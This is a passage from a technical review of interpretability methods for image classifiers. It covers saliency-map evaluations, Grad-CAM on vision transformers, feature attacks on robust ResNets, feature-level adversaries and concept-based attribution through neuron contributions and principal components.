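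Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. People who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, gave a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible spurious signals. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

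Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each of several artefacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to identify a network's group from its Integrated Gradients maps, and tested it on networks it had not seen. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes, depending on the artefact. It was right at least 98% of the time on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, even for images that did not contain the artefact and belonged to other classes.

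Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier measures. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, barely below the 1.000 of a perfect map. This criticism is fair for the numbers in the table, but less so for the comparison between a network that uses the tag and one that does not. Their result doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because their classifier learned from many networks that researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that artefact.

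### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

For vision transformers, the name of an attribution method often doesn't identify a particular map, although the experiments above assume that it does. A transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and a standard one adds a class token, from which it computes the label. To apply Grad-CAM, a researcher could replace the feature maps with the patch tokens, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others, or several other quantities, at any layer. Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard transformer.

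For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. The label depends only on the class token at that point, so changing the patch tokens doesn't affect the score, and their gradients are zero.

Of the 175 papers in the audit, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. If a paper doesn't specify which map it used, readers can't check it or rule out that its authors picked the map that looked best, though the published maps may still be correct. Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, while 17 used them for quantitative analysis or evaluation.

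### Maps of things that are not in the image

Models such as CLIP score how well an image matches a text, so a user can request a map for any word. If the image shows a dog and the user asks for "cat", the map often highlights the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, explain this by the geometry of the model's text vectors. CLIP represents each text as a vector of length 1. Let $a_A$ be the vector for "dog", $a_B$ the vector for "cat" and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

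$$a_B=\cos\theta\; a_A + a_{B\perp A},$$

where the last term is the part of "cat" at right angles to "dog". If the map depends linearly on the text vector, the map $V_B$ for "cat" splits in the same way:

$$V_B=\cos\theta\; V_A + (\text{map for } a_{B\perp A}).$$

The first term is a fainter copy of the dog map. It would disappear only if the two vectors were at right angles, which was not true of any of the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names. Their lowest cosine was 0.097 and the average was 0.59. The argument is approximate for some of the methods, which aren't strictly linear because they set negative values to zero.

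The proposed correction removes the shared part before computing the map. For each word, a language model lists 40 related concepts, such as lookalikes and things that often appear in the same scene. An algorithm picks the concepts most similar to the word and subtracts their directions from the word's vector, so that what remains is at right angles to all of them. Bilgiç and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using nine combinations of method and model. They used AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, to measure how reliably the maps separated present from absent concepts. The score rose in all nine combinations, from 70.7 to 75.5 on average.

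But the correction did not remove the false highlights, and mostly improved the maps for words that matched the photograph. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For matching words, the average IoU between the map and the outlined object rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. For words that did not match, it was 40.1% before the correction and 40.3% after, and it fell in only five of the nine combinations.

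Bilgiç and colleagues call these maps hallucinations, but their own derivation suggests that some are faithful. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" overlap, a dog in the picture raises the score for "cat", and the map shows which part of the image raised it. It is a mistake to read the map as showing that a cat is present. Their corrected map instead shows what in the image supports "cat" in particular.

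### Which results apply to single neurons

In a convolutional network that averages its last feature maps, a neuron's heatmap shows that neuron's own feature map. Producing it doesn't require backpropagating gradients, so Guided Backprop's failure does not apply. The problem with transformers does not apply either, because there is only one grid to choose from.

The randomisation test has to be adapted for neurons. The network uses the class weights only after it has computed a neuron's activation, so randomising them leaves the neuron's heatmap unchanged, as it should. Without the adaptation, this would look like a failure at the first stage. Randomising the convolutional layers changes the feature map and the heatmap together. If skip connections preserve some of the old pattern, the heatmap should still show it.

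Guided Backprop becomes relevant again if someone traces the neuron's value back to individual pixels to get more detail than a 7 by 7 grid. Adebayo and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that some maps of this type hardly distinguish one neuron from another, so a sharp map could mostly show the outlines in the photograph. The bird experiments are relevant to small details even without tracing back to pixels, because each cell of the grid draws on a large part of the image.

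A heatmap can also mislead readers into thinking that a classifier relies on an attribute it barely uses. If a neuron responds to hospital tags, its heatmap will correctly highlight the tag even if the neuron's weight for every diagnosis is close to zero. Finding out whether the classifier relies on the tag also requires looking at the weights. Heatmaps also can't show missing attributes. A low value of the buckle neuron may make a classifier less likely to answer "purse", but the heatmap can't mark where a buckle should have been.

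Neurons may have an advantage when the spurious signal is unknown. If a neuron responds to the hospital tag and the collection includes tagged X-rays, sorting the images by that neuron's value should bring those X-rays to the top, where an engineer could notice the tag without having suspected it. None of these experiments tested this. Sorting would probably work less well for a blurred background, because the heatmap could cover the background in every photograph and the engineer would still have to guess that the blur mattered.

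## How a feature attack works

When wires and fur appear in the same part of a photograph, a feature attack can help show which one a neuron responds to. If raising the neuron's value makes the wires thicker and more numerous while the fur looks the same, the neuron probably responds to wires.

### The objective and the algorithm

Let $x$ be the photograph and $\delta$ the change, with one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. The attack looks for

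$$\max_{\delta}\; r_i(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le x+\delta\le 1,$$

where $r_i$ is the chosen neuron and $\varepsilon$ limits the overall length of the change. No formula gives the best $\delta$ for a network of fifty layers, so the attack approaches it by projected gradient ascent. It repeats four steps, starting from the original photograph:

1. Run the current image through the network and compute the gradient $g$ of the neuron with respect to the pixels.
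2. Divide $g$ by its own length, multiply it by the step size $\eta$, and add the result to the image.
3. If the image is now further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, shrink the whole change until its length is exactly $\varepsilon$.
4. Set pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

As one formula, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the shrinking in step 3,

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\eta\,\tfrac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}-x\big)\Big).$$

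The software library `robustness` uses this procedure, according to the code in its guide *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*. The clipping in step 4 never undoes step 3, because the original pixel values already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value.

The division in step 2 makes every step change the image by the same amount, however weakly the neuron responds. The step size doesn't need tuning for each neuron, but the photograph changes as much for a neuron with a tiny gradient as for a sensitive one. Anyone publishing such images should therefore report the neuron's value before and after the attack.

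The ascent can also fail to start because the last convolutional layer sets negative values to zero. If a neuron's whole feature map is zero, a slight change to the image usually leaves it at zero, so the gradient vanishes. The library has an option to pass the gradient through as if this cut-off were absent, which its guide uses for a related task. The problem doesn't arise for photographs that already excite the neuron.

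### From feature manipulation to feature attack

Engstrom and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2019 under the name feature manipulation. While maximising single neurons of a robust network from various starting images, they noticed that the neuron's attribute appeared gradually when they started from a photograph, so they could stop early and keep most of the original content. They stopped as soon as the neuron's value exceeded that of every other neuron in the layer. They used one neuron to add stripes to randomly chosen photographs and another to add "red limbs".

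They presented the rule as a heuristic, and it favors neurons whose values are generally high. A small change to the photograph is enough for such a neuron to overtake the rest, while one with generally low values may need a drastic change.

Singla and colleagues named the feature attack and used it to explain neurons. They started from the photographs that activated the neuron most, so that the attack would amplify something already in the picture. The early-stopping rule would be of little use with these photographs, since the neuron may well have the highest value in the layer before the first step. They listed a fixed number of steps instead. A year later, Singla and Feizi used fewer and much larger steps.

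| Work | Step size | Number of steps | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Singla and colleagues | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Singla and Feizi | 40 | 25 | 500 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, none of these limits has any effect, and step 3 never changes anything. The greatest possible distance between two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, such as a completely black one and a completely white one, is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, so the attack would never reach a limit of 500, let alone 1,000. From a uniform mid-grey image, no other image is more than 194 away.

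A second reason applies to the first two rows of the table, provided that each step has the length given. Two hundred steps of length 1 can move an image at most 200 from its starting point, and 500 such steps can move it at most 500.

Singla and colleagues probably used pixel values from 0 to 1. If their values ran from 0 to 255, their limit of 500 would correspond to slightly less than 2 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is shorter than the changes of length 3 the network was trained to withstand, and hardly anyone would see the difference, yet their images change visibly. Engstrom and colleagues also give the range as 0 to 1, and Singla and Feizi's heatmap code adds colours on that scale directly to the photograph, which would make little sense if the photograph used a different scale.

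The published attacks are therefore in effect unlimited ascents that end after a set number of steps, even though the objective includes a limit. The number and length of the steps, together with the clipping of pixel values, decide how far the photograph changes. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by less than one level on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. A step of length 40 moves each value by about 26 levels. Long steps follow the gradient less closely because the gradient changes along the way, and two attacks on the same neuron with different settings can produce different pictures. A researcher who wants a gentler attack has to take fewer steps or set a limit far below the published ones.

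### The monkey and the cougar

Singla and colleagues illustrated the method with the neuron whose heatmaps moved between a monkey's body, tail and face. The attack enlarged the monkey's limbs and tail in the photographs, which suggests that the neuron responds to long, thin parts of the animal. The face and body may have turned red in the heatmaps because limbs were nearby, since each heatmap cell draws on a large area.

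The attack narrows down which attribute the neuron responds to but doesn't fully settle it. A new limb has a colour and a texture as well as a shape, and the picture alone doesn't show which of these raised the neuron's value. Engstrom and colleagues' label "red limbs" has the same problem, because a viewer can't tell from a red limb whether the neuron would also respond to a brown limb or to a red object that isn't a limb.

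Singla and Feizi give the example of an image of a cougar behind wires. The red area of the heatmap covered both the animal and the wires. The attack made the wires grow, so Singla and Feizi concluded that the neuron responded to the wires.

The distinction decides how the neuron is classified in their dataset. If it had responded to some part of the cougar, it would have counted as a core attribute of the class, but wires are spurious. In their questionnaire for crowd workers, Singla and Feizi described the attacked images as an aid for cases in which the red area covers several objects, with the cougar and a groom with flowers as examples. Workers could ignore these images in all other cases. (How much people get out of them is a question for experiments with users.)

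This example is more convincing than a picture of wires generated from nothing would be, because the cougar was in the same photograph and largely in the same heatmap cells, so the attack could have amplified its fur or outline instead. Still, wires are thin, straight, dark and repeated, and the neuron could be responding to any of these properties. Researchers also chose both examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how often an attack gives such a clear answer.

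### A neuron with two inputs

A small calculation shows why the attack can separate two attributes in the same place. Suppose that a neuron's value depends only on the amount of wire $a$ and the amount of fur $b$, both in the same cell of the grid:

$$f = 0.9a + 0.1b.$$

With $a=b=1$, the neuron's value is 1 and the heatmap has one hot cell. A neuron with the weights swapped, $0.1a+0.9b$, would have the same value and heatmap.

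The gradient of $f$ is $(0.9,\,0.1)$, and its length is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.906$. An attack of total length 2 moves in this direction, so it raises $a$ by $2\times 0.9/0.906\approx 1.99$ and $b$ by $2\times 0.1/0.906\approx 0.22$. This roughly triples the amount of wire, adds only a fifth more fur, and raises the neuron's value from 1 to 2.81. For the neuron with swapped weights, the attack would mostly add fur instead, so it distinguishes two neurons that no heatmap could.

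The calculation assumes that a unit of wire and a unit of fur require equally large changes to the pixels. In a photograph they probably don't. Suppose that adding a unit of wire takes three times as large a change as adding a unit of fur. The attack then maximises

$$0.9\,\Delta a + 0.1\,\Delta b\quad\text{subject to}\quad (3\,\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2\le 2^2,$$

and the best solution raises both by the same amount, about 0.63. The neuron still gives wire nine times the weight of fur, but the picture shows them growing equally. In general, the ratio of the two increases is the ratio of the weights divided by the square of the ratio of the costs. If wire cost four times as much as fur, the fur would grow more.

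The attack therefore amplifies attributes that raise the neuron's activation a lot relative to the amount of pixel change. A faint overall tint may need little change, whereas a whole new object needs a lot. If an attack changes only colour or contrast, the neuron may still respond more strongly to something that takes more pixel change to draw. The attack also doesn't show whether the amplified attribute explains the original response. The toy neuron has the same gradient whatever is in the photograph, so the attack would amplify wires even if all of the original response had come from fur.

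### Why the network has to be robust

The algorithm doesn't require a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues ran the same optimisation on a standard ResNet-50 and easily found images that gave the chosen neuron a high value. But the images tended to look meaningless. They often looked much like the starting image, and anything new was usually an abstract pattern that was hard to make out.

This can happen because many small effects add up. If the neuron's gradient were 0.001 for every pixel value, its length would be $0.001\times 388$, or about 0.39. A change of length 3 in the gradient's direction would then raise the neuron's value by about 1.16, more than the toy neuron's starting value. Yet a change of that length is too faint to notice when it is spread evenly over the image. Gradient ascent makes whatever change raises the value fastest, whether or not the change is visible.

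Adversarial training discourages this sensitivity, because a network whose neurons react strongly to invisible changes is easy to push into a wrong label. After this training, raising a neuron's activation by a large amount should require visible changes to the image. This is only a tendency, because the training objective limits error on the class label and does not limit how much any one neuron's activation changes. It also covers image changes only up to length 3, while an attack goes much further. Engstrom and colleagues found in experiments that the benefits extended well beyond the training range, but the formula does not guarantee this.

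#### Matching one photograph to another

Their most direct evidence comes from a procedure called inversion. It takes two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and alters the first until the values of all the neurons in the last layer match those of the second. With $R(x)$ for the list of these values, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

On the standard network, this produced an image that looked nearly identical to $x_1$ but had almost the same neuron values as $x_2$. Two images that look nothing alike can therefore have nearly the same last-layer values. On the robust network, the altered image resembled $x_2$, whichever photograph it started from. This also happened when $x_2$ belonged to a class that was absent from the training data.

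Engstrom and colleagues then restricted how far $x_1$ could move. The standard network's neuron values came close to the target after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, some recognisable features of the target appeared in the image.

In a standard network, a list of 2,048 neuron values gives little information about an image's appearance, and a high value of one neuron gives even less. In a robust network, there is at least some reason to expect that raising a neuron's value changes something a person can see.

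#### Maximising one neuron at a time

Engstrom and colleagues also maximised the activation of individual neurons from different starting images, including photographs and random noise. In the robust network, maximising a given neuron produced the same recognisable attribute from every starting image, and that attribute also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. If an attribute appeared from only one starting image, it might come more from that image than from the neuron. Engstrom and colleagues present their evidence as pictures for readers to judge, and they don't measure how many neurons produce a recognisable attribute. Most of the evidence comes from a simplified dataset with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, though the results on the full ImageNet look very similar.

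Robust networks have blind spots too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examined 12 class-score units of a robust ResNet-50, using ten photographs for each and a search method that doesn't need gradients. The search found images that silenced a unit while staying fairly close to the original photograph, and others that differed substantially from the photograph but excited the unit just as much. The second result is less surprising, because a single number can't describe a whole photograph, whereas inversion had matched all the neurons at once. The first is more of a concern for feature attacks, because it means that a robust unit can lose its response without a correspondingly large change to the picture.

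#### The case against regularisers

Another way to get recognisable pictures is to keep the standard network and steer the optimisation towards images that look natural. Researchers do this with regularisers, which are extra terms or operations that discourage noisy images. They may penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image at random before every step, or search only among images that an image generator can produce.

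Engstrom and colleagues object that a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the regulariser. If an image generator has only produced dogs with eyes, its picture for a neuron that responds to fur may also show eyes. A regulariser can also suppress unnatural-looking patterns that the network uses.

Their other objection is that regularisers don't help enough in the last layer. They cite Olah and colleagues, who found that last-layer neurons in a standard GoogLeNet did not correspond to particularly meaningful ideas, even with elaborate regularisers. Engstrom and colleagues also tried random shifts and rotations on VGG16, an older network known for good visualisations. The pictures improved but were still much harder to recognise than those from the robust network.

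The first objection also applies to robust networks, in a different form. Adversarial training adds its own assumption about what images should look like to a person, and Engstrom and colleagues themselves describe it as a prior on what the network can learn. Because this assumption is built into training, the picture reflects how an actual network responds, whereas a picture made with a regulariser may leave out many things the network responds to. But the picture then reflects a robust network, and most people use networks that were not trained this way.

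### What robustness costs

The robust ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained on ImageNet classified 57.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Under worst-case changes of length 3, the robust network classified 35.2% correctly and the standard one 0.1%. Training the robust network also took more computation, because each image required seven search steps before each adjustment of the weights.

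Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from information that a robust network has learned to ignore. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature robust if it still indicates the correct class after a small adversarial change to the image, and nonrobust if it then indicates a different class. In its comparison on medical scans, robust networks produced more readable attribution maps, which were more stable and matched the anatomy better. But as its title indicates, nonrobust features are often useful for classification. A standard network can use them, but a feature attack on a robust network is unlikely to show them.

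Accuracy is a smaller problem when the robust network only detects attributes and a standard network does the classifying, which is how Singla and colleagues mostly used it. But the neuron in the picture then belongs to a different network from the one under study. The standard ResNet-50 has its own neuron 1456, but it is unrelated to the robust network's buckle neuron, and the standard network may have no buckle neuron at all. The buckle neuron is linked to the standard network only statistically, in that the standard network has a higher error rate on purses when the neuron's value is low.

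Such patterns were easier to find when the network under study was also robust. Singla and colleagues searched each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for a rule that picked out photographs with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average and covered at least a fifth of the errors. When they grouped photographs by correct label and allowed one neuron per rule, they found such a rule for 97.7% of classes with a robust network but only 59.6% with a standard one. With decision trees three levels deep, the difference disappeared (89.9% and 90.0%). When they grouped photographs by predicted label instead, the difference shrank (80.4% and 64.9%). The robust network's neurons thus describe much of what makes a standard network fail, though not as well as they describe a robust network's failures.

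Singla and Feizi's noise test gives some direct evidence about the standard network, because it measured that network's own accuracy, but the noise covers whole regions of an image. In the cougar photograph, it would cover both the animal and the wires, so a drop in accuracy would not show which one the standard network had been using. The feature attack can distinguish the animal from the wires, but only for the robust network's neuron.

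### Other ways of optimising an image

Feature attacks use most of the same techniques as several other methods and can produce similar pictures. The methods differ in what the optimisation increases, where it starts and which results it allows.

The user can make feature attacks and adversarial examples with almost the same code. In the robustness library, one function produces both, and for a feature attack the user only replaces the default loss on the class label with a different quantity. An adversarial example usually has a small limit on the change and succeeds if the label becomes wrong while the picture looks the same, whereas a feature attack fails if the picture looks the same. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, note that people usually see adversarial changes to pixels as random or faintly textured noise and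 learn little from it about the network except that it is vulnerable. A feature attack on a standard network often produces similar noise, making it an adversarial example directed at a neuron.

Feature visualisation usually starts from noise instead of a photograph. The recent paper *SALVE* (2025) uses it to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents a layer's values as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The optimisation starts from random noise and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also pads, shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image at random before each step, so that it doesn't favour fine patterns that work in only one exact position.

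When the process starts from noise, the viewer can't be influenced by objects in a photograph, but also has no cougar to compare with the wires. A feature visualisation shows something that strongly excites the feature, while a feature attack shows which of the attributes already in a photograph the neuron responds to most strongly. The choice of seed image is a matter of degree, since Engstrom and colleagues used the same objective with photographs, noise and plain grey. Starting from grey is also useful for explaining predictions.

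A counterfactual image is an altered photograph that receives a different label, ideally after a small and plausible change. To turn class $i$ into class $k$, the optimisation has to raise the difference between their scores, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x(z_k-z_i)=\sum_{j}(w_{kj}-w_{ij})\,\nabla_x r_j.$$

This combines all 2,048 neurons, each weighted by the difference between its weights for the two classes. The image shows what would change the decision, but several attributes may change together, and the image doesn't show which neuron responds to which attribute. A feature attack follows only one of the gradients in the sum and does not use the label. If the wire neuron has a small weight for every class, the attack can fill the photograph with wires and the classifier may still predict "cougar".

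The method with the most similar name is the feature-level adversary of Casper and colleagues, who use "feature" for something that people can recognise in an image. They look for an object or pattern that makes a network misclassify many different photographs. Instead of changing pixels directly, they change the intermediate values of BigGAN, an image generator, and in the most successful version they insert what it produces into a photograph as a square patch covering a sixteenth of the area. With $A$ for the altered image, $C$ for the classifier and $y_{\text{targ}}$ for the wrong label they want, they minimise

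$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over photographs $x$, random transformations $t$ and positions $l$, so the patch can't depend on the details of any one photograph. The second term penalises fine noise. It can also reward patches that look realistic and resemble a specific class other than the target. Without the reward for resembling another class, the simplest patch that makes the network output "fly" might be a picture of a fly, which would reveal nothing unexpected.

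In one case, Casper and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel showed fine patterns and no coherent object, but the generator's patch showed coloured circles. They guessed that the network associated coloured circles with flies and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave the original photograph a 55% probability of being a bee and the altered one a 97% probability of being a fly.

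Feature-level adversaries work directly on a standard network, which avoids the main drawback of feature attacks. However, they reveal an association between an attribute and a class without identifying the neurons responsible. They also depend on an image generator, so Engstrom and colleagues' objection to regularisers applies to them, since the circles might have come from the generator's biases as much as from the classifier. The traffic light answers that objection for the bee, because it came from a real photograph and had the predicted effect. The cougar's neuron could be tested in the same way, by pasting wires from one photograph into another that has none and checking whether the neuron's value rises more than it does for a pasted patch of fur.

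## Attributing a prediction to neurons and directions

Even a neuron whose attribute is beyond doubt may have little to do with a particular prediction. For the neurons just before the class scores, it is easy to work out how much each one contributed. The score of class $i$ is a weighted sum, so the contribution of neuron $j$ is its value times its weight:

$$c_{ij}(x) = w_{ij}\,r_j(x),\qquad z_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{2048} c_{ij}(x) + b_i.$$

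Suppose there were only three neurons, with values 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and weights 0.3, 1.2 and −0.4. Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, so the score is 0.8 plus the constant. The first neuron is four times as active as the second but contributes the same amount, and the third lowers the class's score. Feature-level attribution divides a prediction among neurons or directions in this way, instead of among pixels.

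The division is exact. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the score by 0.6 regardless of the other neurons' values. But removing the attribute from the photograph could change the score by a different amount, because other neurons may respond to it too.

The contributions are still easy to misread. A prediction depends on how the class scores compare, so if another class also gives the first neuron a weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher. The differences $(w_{ij}-w_{kj})\,r_j$ are needed to explain why the network chose class $i$ over class $k$. Zero is also a questionable reference point. A buckle neuron with the value zero contributes nothing to the score for "purse", but if it adds 0.5 for the average purse, the missing buckle lowers this purse's score by 0.5 relative to that average. Subtracting the class average from each contribution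 reveals missing attributes, which heatmaps can't show.

### Choosing which neurons to inspect

Nobody can look at 2,048 neurons for each of 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi ranked them by average contribution. They took the training images that the robust network assigned to class $i$, averaged each neuron's value over them, and multiplied the average $\bar r_j(i)$ by the weight:

$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i).$$

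They called this the neural feature importance and inspected the five highest-ranked neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 neuron-class pairs. Crowd workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, including all five neurons for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Each rank had at least 19 spurious neurons, with more at ranks four and five, so a search that stops at five probably misses some.

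A year earlier, Singla and colleagues had chosen neurons by their connection to errors. Let $F$ be 1 if the classifier gets a photograph wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The mutual information

$$I(r_j;F)=H(F)-H(F\mid r_j)$$

is the amount by which knowing the neuron's value reduces the uncertainty $H$ about whether the classifier errs. They kept the 20 neurons with the highest mutual information in each class and built short decision trees from them, which is how they found the rule about buckles and purses.

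Singla and Feizi pointed out that this approach can miss the most deceptive cases. If a classifier recognises every drake by the water around it, $F$ is always 0, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero for every neuron, including the water neuron. Average contribution would still rank the water neuron highly if the robust network used it.

Mutual information can use the errors of any classifier, whereas feature importance uses the robust network's weights and so describes what that network relies on. Averaging a neuron's contribution over a class favours attributes that appear in most of the photographs. If a neuron adds 1.5 to the score in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the rest, its average contribution is 0.225. A neuron that adds 0.3 in every photograph ranks above it, even though the first neuron may decide the label whenever its attribute is present.

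### A separate heatmap for each feature's contribution

A neuron's contribution can also be divided across the image. In the last layer, this gives the neuron's feature map multiplied by $w_{ij}/49$, which is one term of the sum that gives a class activation map. Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because their features pass through several more layers that set negative values to zero before reaching the score.

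Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues proposed a method for any layer, concept relevance propagation, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It extends an older technique that starts with the class score and passes it back through the network as "relevance". If unit $b$ received a total input $h_b$, of which unit $a$ in the layer below supplied $h_{ab}$, then $a$ gets the same share of $b$'s relevance:

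$$R_{a\leftarrow b}=\frac{h_{ab}}{h_b}\,R_b.$$

A unit that supplied 30% of the input gets 30% of the relevance. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives and passes it on in the same way, until it reaches the pixels.

Concept relevance propagation adds a filter. At a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one feature $c$ and discards the rest:

$$R_{a\leftarrow b}=\frac{h_{ab}}{h_b}\,\delta_{bc}\,R_b,\qquad \delta_{bc}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b \text{ belongs to feature } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

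The resulting heatmap shows where in the image feature $c$ contributed to this prediction, and its values sum to the feature's total contribution.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map mostly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The separate maps placed features that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, two "dots" features on the body, and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. These names came from example images and, like any neuron's name, could be wrong; the "black eyes" feature, for example, might respond to any small dark disc.

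Achtibat and colleagues also chose example images in which a feature was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that excited it most. For several features in VGG-16, the images that excited them most suggested white strokes in general, but the most relevant images showed that the network mainly used these features to detect written characters. One of them, filter 361, responded to faint watermarks and helped to identify safes, whistles, mops and can openers, whose training photographs often carry such marks. It also helped to recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. The filter is therefore spurious for some classes and useful for others, and deleting it would harm both kinds of prediction. Achtibat and colleagues also zeroed the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark on a photograph of a safe, and concluded that these filters had helped the prediction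 but had not decided it.

In another example, four filters responded to buttons and keys, often in the same places. The filters for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse. These filters would have looked nearly interchangeable in heatmaps of their responses alone.

Attribution is less exact in earlier layers than at the last layer, where a neuron's contribution follows directly from how the network computes the score. Dividing relevance in proportion to input is a reasonable convention, but there are other rules for different types of layer, and they can give different maps.

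### Is one neuron the right unit?

Choosing the top five neurons for each of 1,000 classes means making 5,000 choices from 2,048 neurons, so many neurons must be in the top five for several classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons had the label "core" for one class and "spurious" for another, even though the images for the two classes looked quite different.

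A neuron can correctly be labeled core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a neuron that responds to food would be core for "pizza" and spurious for "plate". If the neuron's images for the two classes have no attribute in common, the neuron may be polysemantic, and only then are the conflicting labels evidence against using single neurons as the unit of analysis.

The opposite problem also occurs, when several neurons respond to the same thing. Among the top five neurons for "badger", three had the same five top training photographs. For "groom", four of the five had very similar images, and the crowd workers had labelled three of those four neurons spurious and one core. A person learns little more from inspecting five such neurons than from inspecting one.

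### Principal components of the contributions

Neuhaus and colleagues replace single neurons with directions, which they compute separately for each class. Let $c_k(x)$ be the list of all 2,048 contributions to class $k$ for photograph $x$, and $\bar c_k$ the average of these lists over the training photographs of the class. The method first computes the matrix

$$C=\sum_{x\in\text{class }k}\big(c_k(x)-\bar c_k\big)\big(c_k(x)-\bar c_k\big)^{\top},$$

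which records how the contributions vary together, and then finds its eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_{2048}$. These are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The contributions vary most along $v_1$, and each later eigenvector captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Statisticians call this procedure principal component analysis.

With $\mathbf 1$ for a list of ones, $\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The contribution of component $l$ to the score is

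$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\big\langle c_k(x)-\bar c_k,\;v_l\big\rangle,$$

and the score is again an exact sum:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{2048}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\langle\mathbf 1,\bar c_k\rangle+b_k.$$

The factor $\langle c_k(x)-\bar c_k,v_l\rangle$ measures how far the photograph is from the class average along $v_l$, and $\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle$ converts that distance into a change in the score. The last two terms are the same for every photograph.

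An example with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Let both contribute 0.6 on average, and let one photograph have contributions of 1.0 and 0.8, so that it departs from the average by $(0.4, 0.2)$. Suppose the eigenvectors are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, whose entries sum to 1.4 and −0.2. Then

$$\alpha_1=1.4\,(0.8\times0.4+0.6\times0.2)=0.616,\qquad \alpha_2=-0.2\,(0.6\times0.4-0.8\times0.2)=-0.016.$$

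They add up to 0.6, which is how far this photograph's score exceeds the class average. Nearly all of it comes from the first component, in which both neurons rise together.

Because the components measure departures from the average, they can pick up an attribute that appears in only some photographs of a class, but they are poorly suited to finding one that never varies. If every photograph of a drake had the same amount of water, the water's contribution would end up in the constant $\langle\mathbf 1,\bar c_k\rangle$ and in none of the components. Singla and Feizi's average contribution would show it. The components are also at right angles to each other for mathematical convenience, and the attributes people would name need not be at right angles inside the network.

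A component's heatmap is less direct than a neuron's. Neuhaus and colleagues compute it with Grad-CAM, using $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as the output. By the earlier Grad-CAM formula, feature map $j$ gets a weight proportional to $\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,v_{lj}\,w_{kj}$, where $v_{lj}$ is entry $j$ of the eigenvector. The heatmap therefore blends many feature maps, some with negative weights, and leaves a cell blank wherever their weighted sum is negative.

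### Starting from a gray image

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a uniform gray image $g$, with every pixel value at 0.5, and look for

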